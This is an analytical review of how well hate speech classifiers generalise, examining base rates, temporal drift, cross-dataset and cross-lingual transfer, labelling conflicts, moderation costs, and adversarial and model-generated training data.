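The classifiers also confused quoting hate with expressing it. A separate search shows how hard the two are to tell apart. The team searched the day's 375 million tweets for nine phrases, chosen to be as unambiguous as possible, that called for the killing of Jews, Muslims or Black people. They found 90 tweets, but after reading them judged only five to be real expressions of violent hate. A rule that removed every match would have been wrong 94% of the time.

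Other mistakes came from unusual spellings and missing context. A reply such as "they should all go back" may be hateful or harmless depending on the tweet above it. The annotators judged only the text, so a better classifier could not have fixed all these errors without more information.

In *HateDay*, the team also found that political hate was more common in real tweets than in academic datasets, and that classifiers tended to do better where the targets in the two matched more closely. A classifier trained on attacks against women and immigrants may well miss an attack on the supporters of a party. Whether that is a failure to recognise hate depends on the definition, since many datasets do not count political beliefs as a protected characteristic. Political hate also cannot be the main reason for the low precision. The 2026 audit left it out, and the classifiers still had no threshold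 that gave both high precision and high recall. (GPT-5.1, a large language model used without extra training, had the same problem.)

### Why 9.4%, 40% and 87.2% are not comparable

Because average precision depends on the base rate, the three figures overstate how badly classifiers do on real tweets. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on *HateDay* and 69% on HateCheck, where 2,563 of the 3,728 sentences are hateful. The 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore only 18 points above chance, while the 9.4% on *HateDay* is about thirteen times chance.

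The hateful share of the academic datasets is less certain. *English Hate Speech Superset* (2024), which the same team made by merging 22 datasets, has 338,072 posts, but its published description does not give that share. In the individual datasets, it ranges from about 5% in AHSD to more than a quarter in HateXplain. A random ranking of the merged posts would probably score between 10% and 30%.

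To compare the figures fairly, we need a measure of separation that does not depend on the base rate. Suppose that a classifier's scores for hateful posts follow a bell curve, and its scores for all other posts follow another of the same width. Let *d* be the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. At recall *r*, the false-positive rate is

*f* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*r*) − *d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The earlier formula linking precision to the base rate then gives the precision at each level of recall, and average precision is the average of these values as *r* goes from 0 to 1.

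Under this assumption, a score of 9.4% requires a *d* of about 1.5 when 0.7% of posts are hateful, while a score of 87.2% requires a *d* of only about 1.0 when 69% are hateful. The last column of the table gives estimates, calculated with the formula, of what the classifiers would have scored on each test if they had separated the posts as well as they did on *HateDay*.

| Test set | Random ranking | Reported average precision | Expected with the same separation as on *HateDay* |
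|---|---|---|---|
| *HateDay* | 0.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Academic datasets, if 10% hateful | 10% | 40% | about 50% |
| Academic datasets, if 20% hateful | 20% | 40% | about 65% |
| HateCheck | 69% | 87.2% | about 93% |

On this estimate, the base rate explains the whole gap between HateCheck and *HateDay*, and the classifiers separated hate from other posts better in real tweets than in HateCheck. The base rate also explains the whole gap between the academic datasets and *HateDay*, unless fewer than about 6% of the academic posts were hateful. Random tweets should be easier to separate because most of them look nothing like hate, while HateCheck consists largely of sentences written to confuse classifiers.

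The estimate depends on the shape of the curves. If a classifier ranked 40% of the hateful posts above every harmless one and the rest no better than chance, it could score about 87% on HateCheck and would still score about 40% at *HateDay*'s base rate. Most of the gap would then be real. That shape is unlikely for HateCheck, since three of the four classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested flagged nearly all of its negated sentences, which are harmless. The data published with the 2026 audit include each tweet's classifier score, so someone could test this by giving the harmless tweets less weight until 69% of the weighted sample was hateful, then recalculating average precision.

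The same caution applies to comparisons within *HateDay*. A random ranking would score about 0.16% on the Kenyan sample and more than four times that on the average sample, so a low score for Kenya would not show that classifiers handle Kenyan English worse.

The low precision is a problem for anyone using these classifiers, whatever its cause. Even if a classifier ranks tweets well, a moderator still has to check mostly harmless ones. But the comparison with HateCheck can't show that the classifiers are worse at recognising hate in real tweets.

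### How much human review it would take

A classifier that ranks hateful tweets well can still help moderators decide what to read first. In the 2026 audit, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At a base rate of 0.29%, about 4.5% of the tweets in that group would be hateful, so moderators would read about 22 tweets to find each hateful one. If they read tweets at random, they would read about 345 for each hateful one.

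Tonneau and colleagues simulated a platform where moderators review the tweets with the highest combined scores for hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). They assumed that three people check each tweet, that each person checks 100 tweets an hour, and that an hour's work costs $20 for English, with wages in other languages adjusted for local prices. They measured the share of engagement with hateful tweets that moderators would prevent, as a stand-in for how many people see those tweets.

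With the number of moderators that Twitter had reported, the system prevented only 24.5% of this exposure, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English, about $21 million a year for German, and 7.9% of annual revenue for all eight languages together. The team concludes that hate persists on the platform because of how companies spend their money, not the limits of the technology.

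The cost is this low because moderators start with the tweets that spread fastest. Under these assumptions, checking a tweet in English costs 60 cents, so the English budget covers about 300,000 tweets a day, a tiny share of what people post. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that almost nobody sees, would cost far more. If the scores follow the two bell curves described above, a system with half the hateful tweets in its highest-scoring 3.2% would have 80% of them in its highest-scoring 16%, which is about 15 million tweets a day across the eight languages. At 60 cents each, checking them would cost around $3.3 billion a year, or about two-thirds of Twitter's 2021 revenue, though lower wages in some countries would reduce the total. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from one point on the curve.

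The simulation also treats the reviewers' decisions as correct. Having three reviewers per tweet should catch many of one reviewer's mistakes, but trained annotators using written guidelines agreed only moderately on these tweets. Moderators reviewing 100 tweets an hour would probably disagree at least as often.

### How classifiers age

Even a random sample stops being representative as people start talking about other things. *HateDay* covers one day in 2022, before Twitter changed owners and became X, so it doesn't measure how common hate is there now or whom it targets. Classifiers have the same problem, since their training posts come from a particular period. For example, "gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult in Britain. A classifier trained on older text would not have learned to treat it as abuse.

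In 2020, Florio and colleagues compared random splits of a dataset with chronological ones. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a lexicon of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites their work among studies that found performance fell sharply on text written long before or after the training data. A random split hides this problem because posts from the same week end up in both the training and test sets. With a chronological split, the classifier is trained on earlier posts and tested on later ones, as happens in real use.

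*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and moderation services on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1 on hateful posts fell over the period for most of them. GPT-4o, the best of the group, fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and Perspective from 0.49 to 0.44. The paper suggests that models rely on older associations between words and hate, and miss newer ones.

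But most of the models did better on harmless posts over the same years, which points to a change in class balance. The paper's results make it possible to work out how large that change was. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled anything hateful. For such a model, F1 on harmless posts depends only on the hateful share *b*:

F1 (harmless) = 2(1 − *b*) / (2 − *b*)

Its score rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts in the test must have fallen from about 50% to 29%. This drop alone would lower F1 on hateful posts for every model that makes false alarms.

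GPT-4o's two F1 scores for 2017 imply a recall of about 81% and a false-positive rate of about 31%. If both had stayed the same, its F1 on hateful posts in 2022 would have been about 0.63. It was 0.60, so roughly 13 of the 16 points it lost came from the change in class balance and 3 from everything else, including changes in language. The same calculation for Perspective predicts 0.46, and the actual score was 0.44. Most of the models had training data from well after the test period began, so the experiment is little evidence of how fast a classifier with older training data would decline.

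Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on these posts with their rankings on four standard benchmarks, including HateCheck and HateXplain. The correlations were all slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, and they conclude that fixed benchmarks do not reliably predict performance over time. The benchmarks did not predict the ranking well, but a negative relationship is unproven because, with so few models, the 90% confidence intervals all include zero and some reach as high as 0.24.

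Their second experiment tests new vocabulary more directly. They took 341 Reddit sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", while keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the sentences. Perspective changed its label for about 3%. Class balance cannot explain these changes, because each sentence has the same correct label before and after the replacement. However, the experiment lacks a comparison with ordinary synonyms. Some models might change their labels just as often when one familiar word replaces another, in which case the newness of the word would not be the cause.

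Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found only a small loss in performance over time in *DriftGuard*. They trained a small relative of BERT on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. They set the threshold so that the model would catch at least 85% of the toxic comments in a validation set from the earlier period, and it caught 84.5% of those in the later comments. The share of all comments that were toxic and missed rose by 1.2 points, from about 6.5% to 7.7%.

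The loss was much larger when they trained the same kind of model on Wikipedia comments and tested it on DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote partly to fool classifiers. The model caught only 71% of the hateful posts, and its macro-F1 was 0.53. The share of hateful posts it missed rose by 13 points, about ten times the rise in the test over time. DynaHate differs from the training data in topic, labels and difficulty, so the two tests do not cleanly compare the effect of time with the effect of source. They do suggest that a change of dataset can matter far more than a couple of years on the same sites.

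The small average loss may also hide larger changes for particular groups. The overall wording of the comments barely changed between the two periods, but the share labelled as attacks on someone's identity rose by about 3 points. Xin and colleagues built both samples to contain many more toxic comments than the sites did, so this figure is not an estimate of the rise on the sites themselves. It does show why someone who monitors only overall word patterns could miss a change. A sudden wave of abuse against one group, after a terrorist attack or at the start of a pandemic, might leave those patterns almost unchanged while adding posts of a kind the classifier has never seen.

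## How much of the loss comes from the text, the labels and the class balance

The three explanations predict different results when only one thing changes. When the text is new but annotators apply the same rule as before, scores should fall sharply if classifiers rely on words and topics, but barely move if the problem is that datasets define offence differently. When the posts stay the same but annotators relabel them under a different rule, the difference in definitions should cause a large loss, while reliance on words gives no particular reason to expect one. When only the share of offensive posts changes, precision and macro-F1 should change, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

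Most cross-dataset tests change all three at once, so their results fit every explanation.

### Separating the dataset from the language

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to split the loss into parts. They trained mBERT, a version of BERT that covers about 100 languages, on OLID's English tweets, then tested it without further training on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. MLMA's annotators could give each post one or more of six labels: normal, offensive, abusive, hateful, disrespectful and fearful. Ren and colleagues counted every post as offensive unless its only label was "normal".

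The model's macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. The language was the same, so the team attributed the whole drop to the change of dataset:

dataset effect = 0.795 − 0.431 = 0.364

The scores on French and Arabic were lower still, at 0.366 and 0.254, and the team attributed the extra loss to language:

language effect (French) = 0.431 − 0.366 = 0.065

language effect (Arabic) = 0.431 − 0.254 = 0.177

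They conclude that most of the loss comes from the dataset, particularly its annotation standards. MLMA was collected by searching for terms about identity, and its labels cover a lot of indirect discrimination that contains no swearing, whereas OLID's labels emphasise profanity and insults.

The subtraction does not support the claim about annotation standards, because OLID and the English part of MLMA also differ in topic, class balance and how their makers found the posts. The 0.364 includes the effects of all these differences. Collecting posts by searching for identity terms changes the text at least as much as the labels.

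### What a program with only one answer would score

Class balance is the easiest of these to check. In the English part of MLMA, 88.2% of the test posts count as offensive, compared with 28% in OLID. A program that labeled every post offensive would have an F1 of 0.94 on offensive posts and zero on the others, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. The trained model scored lower, at 0.431, and it also did worse than this program in the other two languages.

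| MLMA test set | Offensive | mBERT trained on OLID | Always "offensive" | Always "not offensive" | Same recall and false-positive rate as on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.2% | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| French | 79.6% | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Arabic | 72.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The last column estimates the effect of class balance alone. On OLID, the model found 67.9% of the offensive tweets, and its macro-F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. With the same rates on MLMA's English posts, it would have scored 0.61, so the change in class balance alone would account for about 18 of the 36 points lost. That leaves about 18 points for the differences in topics, vocabulary and labels together.

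The same adjustment makes the language effect larger. The French and Arabic test sets are more balanced than the English one, so the model should have scored higher on them. It fell short of the last column by 32 points in French and 47 in Arabic, compared with 18 in English. By this estimate, the change of language lowered the score by about 14 points in French and 29 in Arabic, well above the published 6.5 and 17.7. The Arabic score is close to what a program that flagged nothing would get, so the model probably flagged very few Arabic posts.

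These splits are rough, because many combinations of recall and false-positive rate give the same macro-F1. The score of 0.431 on the English posts could come from a model that finds 41% of the offensive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. That model would score 0.67 at OLID's class balance. But 0.431 could also come from a program that flags 55% of posts at random, which would score 0.46 at that balance. A model that scores lower than giving every post the same label may therefore still have learned something. Recall and the false-positive rate for each test set would show which case applies.

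The check is also useful for GenOffense, where Dmonte and colleagues found that the BERT model trained on OHS, the Reddit dataset, transferred worst.

| Test set | Offensive | Always "not offensive" | BERT trained on OHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHSD | 82% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| HateXplain | 58% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| HatEval | 42% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| TRAC | 42% | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| HASOC | 35% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| OLID | 27% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
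| TCC | 10% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

On average the model beat a program that never flags anything by only 4 points. The LSTM trained on OHS scored 0.149 on AHSD, the same as a program that flags nothing. The range of the BERT model's results, from 0.20 to 0.50, mostly follows the class balance of the test sets and is weak evidence of which test sets resemble Reddit.

A model that flags almost nothing may still rank offensive posts above inoffensive ones. If lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost score, the main problem was that the threshold was too high. Otherwise, the model had failed to distinguish offensive posts from the rest in the other datasets.

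### Five hundred new examples and what they cost

To test how easily the loss could be repaired, Ren and colleagues then trained the OLID model further on 50, 200 or 500 MLMA posts in one language, repeating each run three times. With 500 posts, macro-F1 rose from 0.431 to 0.510 in English, from 0.366 to 0.608 in French and from 0.254 to 0.684 in Arabic. With small samples, the OLID model did better than mBERT trained on the same posts without OLID, so some of what it had learned carried over. The English score of 0.510 is only 4 points above the score for always answering "offensive". With 50 or 200 English posts, mBERT without the OLID training repeatedly ended up labelling every post "offensive".

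The extra training also made the model worse on OLID, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Its score there fell from 0.795 to 0.655 after training on the Arabic posts, 0.530 after the French and 0.435 after the English. The three English runs ended at 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248, so a single run could have produced either a usable or an unusable model.

Some of this damage may have occurred because training on 500 posts, nearly nine in ten of them offensive, made the model too ready to flag posts. Labelling every OLID tweet offensive would score 0.22, close to the worst English run, and the damage was greatest for the language with the largest share of offensive posts. Resetting the threshold on a few hundred OLID tweets would show how much of the damage was due to forgetting.

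The alternative is to keep some of the old data in the training set. Ren and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, all using half of MLMA, about 6,500 posts:

| Training | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID only | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| Both datasets merged | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| Merged, with smaller languages sampled more often | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
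| OLID first, then MLMA with some OLID tweets mixed in | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

All three lose only 3 to 4 points on OLID. The team ran each of them once, so differences of a point or two between them mean little. All three also used many times more MLMA posts than the 500-post runs, but their results on MLMA were similar. Their main advantage is therefore that one model keeps its English performance and handles all three languages.

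With the last method, the model found 50.0% of OLID's offensive tweets, down from 67.9%, even though most of the new posts were offensive. It may have done worse because it learned to tell the two datasets apart. Offensive posts are the majority in MLMA but the minority in OLID, so recognising the source would help the model to guess the label.

With every method, the gain was largest for Arabic and smallest for English. The three languages fall in the same order when ranked from most to least even class balance. Ren and colleagues conclude that the class balance of the new data matters more than how different the languages are. The evidence for this is weak, because two unrelated rankings of three languages match one time in six, and the experiments aren't independent, since they all used the same three test collections. Arabic also started with the lowest score, so it had the most room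 to improve.

### Fourteen languages with balanced classes

If class balance were the main obstacle to transferring a classifier between languages, balancing the classes should remove most of the loss. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) used hate speech datasets in 14 languages and sampled most of them so that about half of the training posts were hateful. They trained a model on each language and tested it on all 14, then repeated the experiment with two other models.

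The loss was still large. The published scores for Gemma-4-4B, the newest of the three models, average 0.88 on the training language and 0.55 on the others. A coin toss would score about 0.50. Scores on the other languages ranged from 0.35 to 0.84. Class balance hardly varied across those languages, so it can't explain the spread.

The team found that better transfer correlated most strongly with similarity in grammar and ancestry (rank correlation 0.46), followed by overlap in the years when the posts were collected (0.35). A difference in the number of hateful training posts had only a weak negative correlation (−0.19). Urdu to Hindi and Indonesian to Malay were among the best pairs, but some unrelated languages also did well. The team's main model, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 0.79 on Persian after training on Indonesian data, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on Persian.

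The errors suggested one reason. Models could recognise open slurs and death wishes even across distant languages, so a model trained on Persian could catch a French post telling a "filthy race" to die. Hate that depended on history or local politics usually required a model trained on a related language. A model trained on Spanish caught crude insults about Chinese feminists but missed an insult that relied on the story of a Tang dynasty emperor. Bokaei and colleagues suspect that shared culture also helps, but they did not measure its effect.

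Differences in how the datasets define hate may still contribute to the loss. Most define it as an attack on people because of their identity, but some include political views or social class, and the Urdu definition also covers profanity. The team gives the same definition for English and French, yet models transferred between the two languages lost 16 to 18 points. This doesn't establish that models lose points even when the labeling rules stay the same, because the English posts come from 22 merged datasets whose makers had their own rules.

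The team also grouped languages that transferred well to one another and trained on several at once. A model trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian scored 0.93 on Arabic, above the 0.91 for the model trained on Arabic. In their tests with Gemma-4-4B, no model trained on a single other language scored above 0.71 on Arabic. Combining three languages seems unlikely to account for the whole difference between 0.71 and 0.93, so the result needs replication.

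### New text under the same labelling rule

Teams that labelled all their own data provide better evidence about the effect of the text. Toraman and colleagues' classifiers lost little performance when they moved to a new topic under the same labelling rule. Class balance also hardly changed. In English, between 6.6% and 8.1% of the tweets on each topic were hateful.

Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *DoDo Learning*, found a larger loss. They collected 28,000 tweets addressed to footballers and British members of parliament, half to men and half to women, and had annotators label each as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. Their model was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT.

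| Test tweets | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.560 (MPs) | 9 points |
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.576 (footballers) | 11 points |
| Women | 0.722 | 0.724 (men) | none |
| Men | 0.718 | 0.690 (women) | 3 points |

Changing the gender of the target hardly affected scores, but moving between football and politics lowered them by about 10 points. The labelling and the class balance changed along with the text. Crowd workers labelled the football tweets, while a small trained team labelled the political ones and agreed more often (a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.50). Between 34% and 51% of the football training tweets were positive, but at most 5% of the political ones were. The change of text alone therefore probably accounts for less than 10 points of the loss.

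Williams and colleagues also trained their models further on the new group. About 125 tweets usually brought a clear gain, and performance on the original group generally held up. This is very different from the forgetting in the OLID experiment, even though the class mix changed in both. Conflicting labels may have caused much of that forgetting, because in *DoDo Learning* the new tweets were labelled by the same rule as the old ones. But *DoDo Learning* also used a stronger model, DeBERTa rather than mBERT, so the comparison cannot show how much the labels mattered.

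Performance fell much more when classifiers were tested on hate speech against a different social group from the one they were trained on. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) built collections of hate speech against ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, and Black people. They drew each collection's hateful posts equally from the same four datasets and made each collection 30% hateful, so neither the mix of labelling rules nor the class balance could explain a difference. F1 on hateful posts often fell from above 0.70 on the training group to below 0.40 on another, which is lower than the 0.46 a classifier would score by labelling every post hateful.

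Losses were smaller between related kinds of target, such as race and religion, than from either of those to gender and sexuality. This strongly supports the view that classifiers learn the vocabulary of particular prejudices, but the team's choice of harmless posts may have encouraged them to do so. For example, a collection about women contained hate against women and harmless posts that either were about women or named no group. The posts that named no group would have made any mention of women a useful clue to hate. The team also duplicated some scarce hateful posts, apparently before splitting the data, which would put copies in both parts and inflate scores on the group used for training.

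When the labelling rule stayed the same, changing the text lowered scores by anywhere from almost nothing to 30 points or more. The size of the drop appeared to depend on how much a topic or the name of a group helped to predict the label.

### New labels on the same text

Few teams have tried the reverse. The closest attempt is *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025), although its main aim was to improve the detection of veiled hate. The team trained BERT on each of four datasets (Waseem and Hovy's tweets, AHSD, Founta's tweets and HateXplain) and tested it on the other three. Every test used 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts, which kept the class balance fixed.

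They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to relabel the training posts that seemed most responsible for errors. They found these posts by running each classifier on 500 carefully checked examples and, for every mistake, picking out the most similar training posts whose label matched the classifier's wrong answer. In one condition they relabelled only training data, and in another they also relabelled test data.

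| Labels | Average F1 over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|
| Original labels throughout | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o labels in training only | 0.743 |
| GPT-4o labels in training and test | 0.760 |

These averages, calculated from the published scores, suggest that conflicting labelling standards have a small effect. Matching the test labels to the training labels added less than 2 points, and relabelling both the training and test data barely changed the scores. If conflicting standards caused most of the loss between datasets, having one annotator correct the labels in all four should have helped more.

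However, the team relabelled only some of the posts. In the training data, GPT-4o reviewed 49% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and 28% of Founta's, but only 12% of HateXplain and 6% of AHSD. Relabelling both the training and test data raised scores on the first two test sets by 3 to 4 points compared with the original labels, and lowered them on the other two by 3 to 5. This is roughly what we would expect if labels matter, since models trained on GPT-4o's labels were still tested mostly against the old labels in HateXplain and AHSD. Four datasets are too few to be sure, and the sets with the most relabelled posts may simply have become easier.

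Other teams have relabelled old datasets under a single definition. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 people who work on hate speech and online safety relabelled samples from existing Greek, English and French datasets, and some of the original labels did not fit the new definition. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) describes a relabelling of HateXplain under the United Nations definition of hate speech. Agreement between annotators was only slightly higher than in the original dataset (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52, compared with 0.46), so a shared definition does not ensure that annotators choose the same labels.

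### An experiment that would separate the causes

A team could measure the effects of text and labels by labelling two collections under two rules. OLID and HatEval would be good choices, because both come from Twitter and their definitions conflict. One group of annotators would label every post under OLID's rule and another group would label every post under HatEval's, so that neither set of judgements influenced the other. The team would then train four classifiers, one for each combination of collection and rule, and test them all on the same held-out HatEval tweets, labelled under HatEval's rule.

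| Training posts | Training labels | What differs from the test |
|---|---|---|
| HatEval | HatEval's rule | nothing |
| OLID | HatEval's rule | text |
| HatEval | OLID's rule | labels |
| OLID | OLID's rule | text and labels |

The gap between the top two rows would measure the loss from the text, and the gap between the HatEval rows would measure the loss from the labels. If the classifier in the bottom row lost more than those two losses combined, each cause would be making the other's effect worse. A broader labeling rule marks more posts as offensive, so the team would need to give all the training sets the same share of offensive posts, which it could do by sampling.

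To measure the effect of class balance, the team would reweight the harmless test posts so that offensive posts made up 1%, 10% or 50% of the total. They would report recall, the false-positive rate and macro-F1 for each share. They would also score each classifier twice, at its original threshold and at one reset on a few hundred posts from the new source. If a classifier recovered after the reset, the only problem was that its original threshold was too strict or too lenient for the new source.

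With 5,000 posts from each collection and three annotators for each rule, the experiment would need 60,000 judgements. That is fewer than the about 75,000 needed for three annotators to label every post in a dataset the size of AHSD. The annotators would need detailed guidelines, or their own opinions would blur the difference between the two rules.

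## Whether more or different training data closes the gap

More training data is the usual remedy for a classifier that does badly on new text, but how well it should work depends on why the classifier fails. If the classifier has learned shortcuts, posts from many sources should help, because a word that predicts offence in one dataset will often be harmless in another. If datasets follow different labelling rules, combining them should help little, because similar posts will have opposite labels. If the datasets don't resemble the text the classifier will be used on, adding posts from that setting should help more than adding more such datasets.

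### Thirteen Twitter datasets combined

In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) make the best case for combining datasets. They gathered 13 datasets, kept only English tweets and removed near-duplicates, which left 83,230 tweets, a third of them hateful. They also tried to reconcile the labels. For example, they counted an offensive tweet from OLID as hateful only if it was aimed at a group.

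They trained four language models on the pool's 58,213 training tweets, on whichever single dataset gave the best average, and on a small sample of the pool. Half the tweets in the sample were hateful, and it was the same size as the single dataset (between 1,146 and 5,290 tweets). The table gives the average macro-F1 over the test sets of 12 of the datasets, followed by the macro-F1 on a new test set.

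| Model | 12 tests: pool | 12 tests: small sample | 12 tests: best single dataset | New test: pool | New test: small sample | New test: best single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| TimeLMs | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

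On the 12 test sets, training on the pool beat training on the best single dataset by 10 to 12 points. But the pool included training tweets from all 12 datasets, so every test set came from a dataset also used in training. A model trained on one dataset had that advantage on only one test set.

The new test set removes this advantage. Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected tweets from International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022, and an expert labelled them. On these tweets, training on the pooled datasets beat training on the best single dataset by at most 4 points, and with BERT, pooling did no better than the best single dataset.

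The small balanced sample did best on the new test, although it had less than a tenth of the pool's tweets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados see this as a sign that balancing the classes matters. That is plausible, since only 29% of the pool's training tweets were hateful, and a model trained on a balanced sample tends to flag more tweets as hateful. But the new test has only 20 hateful tweets and 151 others, so catching one more hateful tweet would raise macro-F1 by about 2 points. The pool's advantage over a single dataset is therefore equivalent to catching one or two more hateful tweets, and the small sample's smallest lead over the pool is equivalent to catching about three.

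### Why pooling helps in some studies and not in others

GenOffense agrees with this study when both make the same comparison, despite an apparent contradiction. Dmonte and colleagues trained a BERT model on all eight datasets, and it beat the model trained on the best single dataset by 11 points on average, almost exactly the gain in the Twitter study. The gain disappeared when they left out the test dataset's own training posts.

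A third experiment shows the same thing. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) trained BERT on seven datasets and then on sixteen, in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. HateXplain was among the original seven, and adding the other nine hardly changed the score on it (0.777 to 0.780). Scores rose much more on newly added datasets, from 0.59 to 0.77 on HatEval and from 0.49 to 0.91 on AHSD. If the extra data had made the model better at recognising hate in general, the HateXplain score should have improved too, unless noise in the labels had already capped it.

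The studies also differ in their labels. Antypas and Camacho-Collados tried to make every dataset a hate speech dataset, while GenOffense combines datasets labeled for offensive language with datasets labeled only for hate. When AHSD was the test set, 27% of the training pool came from the two hate-only datasets, HatEval and OHS. Most tweets in AHSD are offensive but not hateful, which may be why BERT scored only 0.38. But conflicting labels can't be the whole explanation, because an LSTM trained on the same pool scored 0.87. Nobody has pooled the same posts once with matching labels and once with conflicting ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

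Class balance also inflated the gain from pooling in the Twitter study. One of the 12 test sets, about prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic, was 97% hateful after relabelling. Models trained on the best single dataset scored between 0.10 and 0.20 on it, and the pooled models scored between 0.49 and 0.68. A program that labelled every tweet hateful would have scored 0.49. This test set accounted for between a quarter and a half of the pooled models' average advantage, probably in part because they flagged tweets as hateful more often.

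### Posts written to fool a classifier

A team can also write training posts that target a classifier's shortcuts. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write posts that a model would mislabel, and showed them the model's label for each one. After each round of about 10,000 posts, the team trained a new model on data that included them, and the annotators tried to fool that model in the next round. The four rounds produced 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful.

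From the second round on, annotators wrote half the posts by making small edits to other posts that reversed the correct label. An annotator might change the target of an insult from Black people to the local council. The two posts share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on those shared words will get one of them wrong.

A large amount of training data had done little to make the starting model reliable. The team had trained it on 11 public datasets with 468,928 posts, more than five times as many as in GenOffense. Annotators still fooled it with 55% of their posts, and it labelled only 60% of HateCheck's sentences correctly, less than the 69% it would have scored by calling them all hateful. By the fourth round, annotators fooled the model with 28% of their posts, and that model scored 95% on HateCheck.

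A model trained only on the second round, about 8,000 posts, had a macro-F1 of 0.75 on test posts from the fourth round. The starting model, trained on 469,000 ordinary posts, scored 0.61, so the smaller, well-chosen training set worked better on this kind of test. But the training and test posts came from the same project, with the same definition of hate and some of the same writers. In the second round, the team found that scores dropped substantially on posts by annotators whose work was not in the training data, so they made sure that about half of each test set came from such annotators.

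HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test either. Vidgen worked on both projects, and in the second round the annotators had a list of known weaknesses much like those that HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and found 21 posts that matched HateCheck sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

A RoBERTa model trained through all four adversarial rounds had near-perfect results on HateCheck, but its average F1 was 0.75 when Zhang and colleagues later tested it on four other benchmarks. The public version of the Twitter model by Antypas and Camacho-Collados, trained without any adversarial posts, averaged 0.79. The Twitter model had an advantage because it had trained on tweets from some of the benchmarks, but it also led by 3 points on a benchmark of machine-written text that was new to both models.

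### Posts written by language models

Writing posts by hand is slow, but language models can produce hundreds of thousands in days. *PersonaHate* mainly tests whether model-written posts make good training data. Zhang and colleagues began with posts from 4chan's politics board that Perspective had scored as likely attacks on someone's identity. GPT-4o wrote a description of each post's probable author. The team then added descriptions of ordinary people from another collection and selected 2,285 descriptions that differed from each other as much as possible.

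Eight language models then wrote short monologues in the voice of each character, one positive and one negative about each of 34 groups. After removing refusals, the team had 791,283 texts. Six language models and moderation tools classified each text, which counted as hateful if at least four labeled it hateful. These labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 87% of a sample of 400 texts. The final training set had 67,452 texts, half of them hateful and spread almost evenly over the groups.

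The team trained four existing detectors further on this set. One of the four benchmarks, HateBenchSet, contains text that language models wrote about the same 34 groups. The other three, HateXplain, AHSD and Measuring Hate Speech (a collection of social media comments), contain text written by people. The table gives F1 scores, and its last two columns are averages of the published scores.

| Detector | HateBenchSet: before | HateBenchSet: after | Human-written: before | Human-written: after |
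|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (BERT) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Vidgen and colleagues' model | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados' model | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their data can substantially improve generalisation across datasets. These four detectors improved mostly on machine-written text, gaining on average 8 points on HateBenchSet and about half a point on posts by people. The Twitter model fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on AHSD, which had been part of its original training data. Scores on the human-written tests may be slightly too high, since the team chose the four-vote threshold using HateXplain.

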